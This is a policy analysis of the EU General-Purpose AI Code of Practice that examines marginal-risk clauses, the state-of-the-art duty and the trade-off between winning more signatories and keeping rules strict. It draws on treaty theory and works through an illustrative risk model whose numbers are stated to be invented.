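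The AI Office took a position on these clauses at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. According to the European Commission, the Office chairs this group of signatories, and a document called the Vademecum contains the group's rules of procedure and list of members.

The Office published its report on the meeting on 3 August, according to the German trade publication Digital Magazin. The report limits marginal-risk clauses to exceptional circumstances and sets strict requirements for proof and procedure. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* also mentions exceptional circumstances, but describes the other condition more mildly, as "appropriate safeguards".

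Digital Magazin adds that a company must document which competitor's model it is relying on and which checks it will still carry out, and that the Office may reject its evidence. CADE's summary doesn't include these details, so they may be the magazine's own interpretation. The magazine also notes that the Office has not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

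How much the restriction matters will depend on that method. A company can download an open model, test it and show the AI Office that it helps with dangerous tasks. Proving that a competitor's closed model is unsafe is much harder, because the company cannot see the competitor's monitoring or safeguards. A test might show that the model answered a dangerous question, but not whether the competitor noticed and closed the user's account. Strict proof requirements would therefore probably limit marginal-risk claims mostly to open models and well-documented failures of closed ones.

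The two accounts also differ on what the clauses permit. CADE describes companies that consider "advancing model capabilities" because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. Its second summary, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, refers to changing a company's "safety approach". Building a stronger model is a different decision from weakening the safeguards on an existing one. A company might have a good reason to keep up with a careless competitor's research, for example to develop defences, but no reason to remove the filters from its own product.

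The AI Office's position is stricter than leaving the matter to each company, but the Office still accepts the clauses in principle. It could have read Measure 4.2 more strictly, as a ban on releasing any model that would be unacceptably dangerous if no other model existed. That reading would have conflicted with the published policies of several leading signatories just before enforcement began. The Office may also have thought that the stricter reading would sometimes be wrong, since a safeguard that no longer prevents any harm has little value.

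### What pushes the standard up?

A company must keep its Framework "at least state-of-the-art" and update it without undue delay after each review. This duty helps prevent a general decline in standards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests advanced models, reads it as a duty to "meet and exceed" best practices. On that reading, the duty also pushes up the standard for safeguards, because companies describe their safeguards in the Framework.

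METR based its template mainly on the Code but does not consider the template state of the art. A company that copied it and filled in every heading could still fall short. The template also draws on SB 53, a California law that asks large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The Code demands more because its standard goes beyond that consensus.

A better test can affect models already on the market too. The Code's examples of reasons to update a Model Report include a material improvement in state-of-the-art evaluation that undermines the company's case that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a researcher finds a way to draw out hacking skills that standard tests miss. A company that released its model months ago may have to assess it again, even though neither the model nor the company's own methods have changed. One careful researcher can therefore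 raise the testing standard for every signatory, while the Code has no equivalent rule that lowers it when a developer becomes careless.

Companies must also record why they chose a best practice or state-of-the-art method, and give that record to the AI Office on request. If five companies can explain why they test for a certain danger, the sixth will find it harder to justify leaving the test out. In its first requests for information, the Office asked several developers about outside evaluation and monitoring, so it may already have answers to compare.

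However, comparison is difficult when companies measure different things. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, and that they less consistently consider special arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, which may change the risk. These differences can make a weak test hard to spot. If one company reports a score of 40% on its own questions and another reports 60% on a different set, the AI Office cannot tell from the scores which model is more dangerous or which company tested more thoroughly.

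*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the more basic problem is that the Office enforces definitions developers partly set for themselves, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. The paper also claims that developers do not have to disclose such choices as decisions. That is too strong for signatories, which must justify their criteria in the Framework and explain in the Model Report why they went ahead. But the AI Office keeps those documents confidential, so a public taxonomy would let outside researchers notice when several companies lowered the same standard at once.

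Some companies explain their practices voluntarily. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, as enforcement approached, OpenAI described how it aligned its safety, security and transparency work with the Code. Competitors and critics can measure the company against such an account, though the company chooses what to include.

The AI Office can raise the standard itself by issuing guidance, because signatories accept that the chapter must be read in line with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. At the Taskforce's July meeting, for instance, the Office presented ways for companies to analyse how people use a model after release and feed the results into their risk assessments. Digital Magazin treats such analysis as a new obligation, but CADE says only that it can support monitoring. Measure 3.5 already requires companies to monitor their models,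 so the presentation may still affect what the Office regards as adequate monitoring.

The Taskforce could also influence best practice more directly. If its members agree that a method is the best available, that is good evidence that developers accept it. But they could also agree on an undemanding method. Having the AI Office as chair offers some protection against this. So does the requirement to go beyond best practice in evaluations, because the companies on the Taskforce do not control university research.

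The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It relates the Code's requirements to best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into recommendations and a detailed checklist. Because this standard comes from outside the AI industry, AI developers cannot lower it by becoming less careful themselves. But the study covers only the division of responsibility and the resources and culture that support it, so a company could have an excellent risk committee that still accepts too much risk.

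A review of the Code could close its gaps, for example by expressly restricting marginal-risk clauses or making the security exemption depend on each dangerous ability. When the final text came out, the Code's chairs urged the Commission to set up regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts. They wanted the reviews to be predictable for companies and thought they could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. They also proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

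Immediate updates would be hard to make under a voluntary code, because the AI Office has to invite signatories to sign each new version. Companies that disliked a change could decline to sign it, unless they had agreed to such updates beforehand. They could also decline after an ordinary review. On a two-year cycle, the first review would fall in July 2027, and developers could again make weaker rules a condition of signing.

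## When is a weaker standard worth accepting for more signatures?

If some companies won't sign unless the rules are weakened, the drafters have to choose between a demanding code with fewer signatures and a milder one with more. Governments face the same choice when they negotiate treaties. Researchers call it a trade-off between breadth (how many parties join) and depth (how much the agreement makes them change).

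A weaker standard is worth accepting if the companies that sign because of it reduce risk by more than the other signatories increase it by doing less. This is hard to check because it depends on what each company would have done under a version of the code that was never adopted.

### Why agreements tend to be either broad or deep

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious program". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, quotes his conclusion that, where all significant parties must agree, they adopt only measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Suppose nine of ten countries want to halve their cod catch and the other will accept a cut of only 10%. If all ten must agree, and each cares only about its own gains, they will agree on 10%. Underdal recognised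 that the more ambitious parties can sometimes persuade, pay or pressure the least enthusiastic one into accepting more. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, those the agreement cannot do without, really have a veto.

The economist Scott Barrett started from a different problem. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes the finding as either many countries promising very little or a few promising a lot.

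The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, illustrates Barrett's model with ten identical countries that share a resource such as clean air. Each country's net benefit is 10Q − 0.125q², where Q is the total pollution the ten countries prevent and q is the amount that country prevents. Each country benefits from everyone's efforts but pays only for its own. If each maximizes its own net benefit, it prevents 40 units, and the ten countries' combined net benefit is 38,000. If they instead maximized their combined net benefit, each would prevent 400 units and the combined net benefit would be 200,000.

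That agreement would collapse, because a country that left would save most of its costs and still benefit from what the others did. In the end, only three countries sign. Each prevents 120 units and gets a net benefit of 4,600, while the seven outsiders get 6,200 each. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The total net benefit is 57,200, not much more than with no treaty.

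A less ambitious treaty can do better. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) showed that lower targets may attract enough extra members to reduce total emissions, though not to the ideal level. For a similar model, *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that a treaty can keep m members if m ≤ 1 + 2/w, where w is the weight each member gives to the other members' interests when it sets its own contribution. At full weight (w = 1), the limit is three members. If w falls to 2/9, all ten countries in the FAO's example can join. Each would then prevent 120 units, and the total net benefit would be 102,000, which is only about half the ideal but far more than three ambitious members achieve. Barrett (2002) also concluded that countries often do better with a treaty mild enough for all of them to join, although he had to relax the usual assumption about how rationally they behave.

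All this assumes that the mild treaty changes what its members do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, warned that it may not. They were replying to scholars who had concluded that enforcement mattered little, since countries mostly comply with treaties even when enforcement is weak. Downs and his co-authors compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that hardly rehearses may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

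One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some successful treaties look rather shallow. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, but most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution won consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution got worse. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, similarly asked whether the Paris climate agreement won the support of 195 states because it required very little of them.

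### How well does the theory fit the Code?

Underdal's law fits the Code only loosely. Companies had no vote on the text, and if one refused it, the others could still sign. No company's signature was legally decisive, because the Commission judged the Code's adequacy by what it covered, not by who had signed. A company could have something like a veto only if the Commission decided it needed that company's signature.

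The law of the least ambitious program also assumes that parties are free to do as they like if they fail to agree, which Hovi and Sprinz identify as one of its limits. A developer that rejects the Code still has to comply with the AI Act. This should make deeper commitments possible, because a developer gains less freedom by rejecting the Code than a state does by rejecting a treaty.

Barrett's model also fits the Code poorly because its members do more whenever another country joins and less when one leaves, which gives each country a reason to stay. A signatory's duties under the Code don't depend on how many companies sign. The nearest equivalent is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless.

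In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) raised the more basic objection that the trade-off arises only when every member has to adopt the same policy. If eleven countries, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, choose a common limit by majority vote, the sixth country's preference wins. If only the first five join, the third country's preference wins and the limit is stricter, so those five have a reason to keep the others out. But if each country can have its own limit, as under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a reluctant country can join on easier terms without loosening anyone else's limit.

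The Code gives a reluctant company some room to choose a lighter burden, because each company sets its own risk tiers and can sign a single chapter, as xAI did. But there is only one text, so when the drafters delete a Measure to please one company, they delete it for every company.

A weak first version of the Code might also be worth accepting to get companies to sign, because a later version could be stricter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that countries face a trade-off between breadth and depth when they first make a trade agreement as a group, and they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. I would not rely on this, because signatories can decline to sign the stricter version.

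Strong enforcement is a better way to get both wide participation and strict rules. According to Downs and colleagues, limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978. Governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. The AI Office can similarly restrict a model's availability in the EU, but only for breaches of the Act.

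Most of the work on this question is theoretical. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, wrote that researchers had not yet systematically studied the trade-off between depth and participation. Downs and colleagues asked whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem aggressively and including everyone, and answered, "We do not know."

### A worked example with invented numbers

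The treaty models add up pollution, to which every country contributes a little. A safety code has to prevent disasters, and a single developer may be enough to cause one. If developer i has a probability p_i of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The term 1 − p_i is the chance that developer i does not cause a catastrophe. The symbol ∏ means we multiply these terms for all developers, which gives the chance that none of them causes one. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

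Suppose four developers each have a 1% risk and a fifth, less careful one has a 5% risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Without a code, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.95, or 8.7%. The drafters can choose between a strict code and a lax one. The strict code would halve the risk of each of the first four, but the fifth would refuse to sign it. The lax code would lower the fifth's risk to 3% and change nothing at the other four.

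| Situation | Each of the four | The fifth | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 1% | 5% | 8.7% |
| Strict code, which the fifth refuses | 0.5% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Lax code, which all five sign | 1% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Lax code, which the fifth refuses too | 1% | 5% | 8.7% |
| Strict terms for the four, lax terms for the fifth | 0.5% | 3% | 4.9% |

The two codes are almost equally good, because each removes about two percentage points of risk. The strict code lowers four developers' risk by half a point each, while the lax code lowers one developer's risk by two points. The lax code is better only if it brings the fifth developer's risk below about 3.1%.

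The drafters also have to be confident that the fifth developer will sign. If it refuses the lax code too, they have given up the improvement at the other four for nothing. If the lax code would bring the fifth to 3%, they would need to be about 97% sure of its signature for that code to be the better choice on average. If the code would bring it to 2%, they would need to be only about 64% sure.

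Gilligan's argument supports the arrangement in the last row of the table, which is by far the best of the five. It might fail in negotiation, though, because the four careful companies would ask why a less careful competitor should get easier terms.

The example slightly understates the lax code's benefit, because it assumes that the code does nothing at the first four developers. If the code brought each of them to 0.8%, it would beat the strict code as long as the fifth fell below about 3.8%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what the drafters concede. They might drop a duplicate report with almost no loss of safety at the other companies, but removing a test that finds dangerous capabilities could make those companies much less safe.

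### What the example leaves out

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, but the developers may rely on the same flawed test or face the same hackers. In the extreme case, the first four developers would fail only when the fifth did too. The total risk would then be the fifth developer's 5% without a code, still 5% under the strict code, and 3% under the lax one. This overlap strengthens the case for winning over the riskiest developer. The case is also stronger if the careful companies might relax their own safeguards because the fifth has weak ones. But a code can make risks overlap if every signatory adopts the same test and that test misses a danger.

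The example also assumes that no rules apply to a company that refuses the code. Suppose the AI Act alone would bring the fifth developer from 5% to 4%. The strict code would then give a total of 5.9%, and the lax code would have to bring the fifth developer to about 2.0% to match it. So the better the AI Office can enforce the Act against companies that refuse to sign, the less it should concede for their signatures. If it has too few staff to investigate them, a signature that comes with a Model Report is worth more. The concession would also lower the standard that the Office applies to companies that still refuse.

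Finally, a signature may change nothing. If the fifth developer signs the lax code and carries on as before, the total risk is 8.7%, the same as if it had refused, but the list of signatories looks much more impressive. Similarly, the four careful developers might have halved their risks without the strict code. Testing this would mean comparing each company's conduct after signing with an estimate of what it would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, what the party was doing when it signed and the direction in which it was already moving. The second suits AI developers better because they revise their safety policies so often.

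An empty signature can still become useful because it gives the AI Office documents to check and promises to hold the company to if the company later wants to cut back.

### Whose signature does a concession win?

In the example, the company that the concession wins over is also the most dangerous one, but it need not be. Underdal's law is about the least enthusiastic party, and a company's lack of enthusiasm for a code can have little to do with how careful it is. The company may want to protect trade secrets, object to the copyright chapter or dislike European regulation. A careful company that intends to keep its promises may even be more hesitant to sign than a careless one that doubts anyone will check.

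A concession gains a signature only from a company that would sign the weaker text but not the stronger one. The least careful developer may not be such a company, because it may sign both texts or refuse both. Meta's refusal to sign does not prove that it is less careful than its competitors.

Suppose that one of the four careful developers also refuses the strict code, because it fears that outside testers will leak its methods. Three developers then each have a 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the fourth stays at 1%, and the fifth stays at 5%, for a combined risk of 7.4%. If the drafters drop outside testing, the fourth developer signs, but the weaker code brings each of the four only to 0.8%. The fifth still refuses, and the combined risk rises to 8.0% despite the extra signature.

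The drafters may not know which company they need to satisfy. A company that would sign the strict text anyway has good reason to pretend it wouldn't, because the threat carries little risk and may win it easier rules. The drafters may also be tempted to satisfy the best-known company, whose signature would make the most news, instead of the one whose conduct would change the most.

### How could one tell that a signature was bought?

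The drafters traded a weaker provision for a company's signature if they weakened it to win that signature and the company would have refused to sign without the change. Only one of these conditions holds if the drafters gave way to a company that was bluffing, or if they weakened a rule for their own reasons and happened to win a signature.

| Evidence | For a bought signature | Against it |
|---|---|---|
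| The company's threat | It makes its signature conditional on a particular provision | It complains in general terms, or asks for a change without a threat |
| Timing | The drafters keep the provision until they learn of the threat | They plan the change before the company asks for it |
| The drafters' reasons | Internal records mention the signature | Records give other reasons, and groups with nothing to gain asked for the same change |
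| The company's decision | It refuses the stronger text and signs the weaker one | It signs although the drafters rejected its main demands, or refuses although they granted them |
| Other benefits | The company had the same benefits on offer while it was still refusing | A change to another chapter or a promise of leniency came at the same time |
| Later versions | It leaves when the provision returns | It signs the stricter version too |

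If the changes to a draft match a company's demands, that is a reason to look for this evidence, but not a substitute for it. Even a company that promises in a letter to sign if the drafters delete a certain Measure could be bluffing. If a later version restored the Measure, whether the company stayed would be a better test of what it would have done, although it might leave for a new reason.

Statistics are little help in judging whether weakening the code gained signatures, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. If six of them sign a weakened code, that number alone does not show how many would have refused the stronger text. Counting all signatories is even less informative, because a start-up without an advanced model counts as much as Google.

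Deleting a provision to win a company's signature could still have been worthwhile. Showing this would require evidence that the company began doing something because it signed, such as hiring outside testers for the first time. It would also require checking whether the other signatories stopped doing what the deleted provision had required. The concession did little harm if they continued voluntarily, but if they stopped, the added risk has to be weighed against whatever the new signatory improved.
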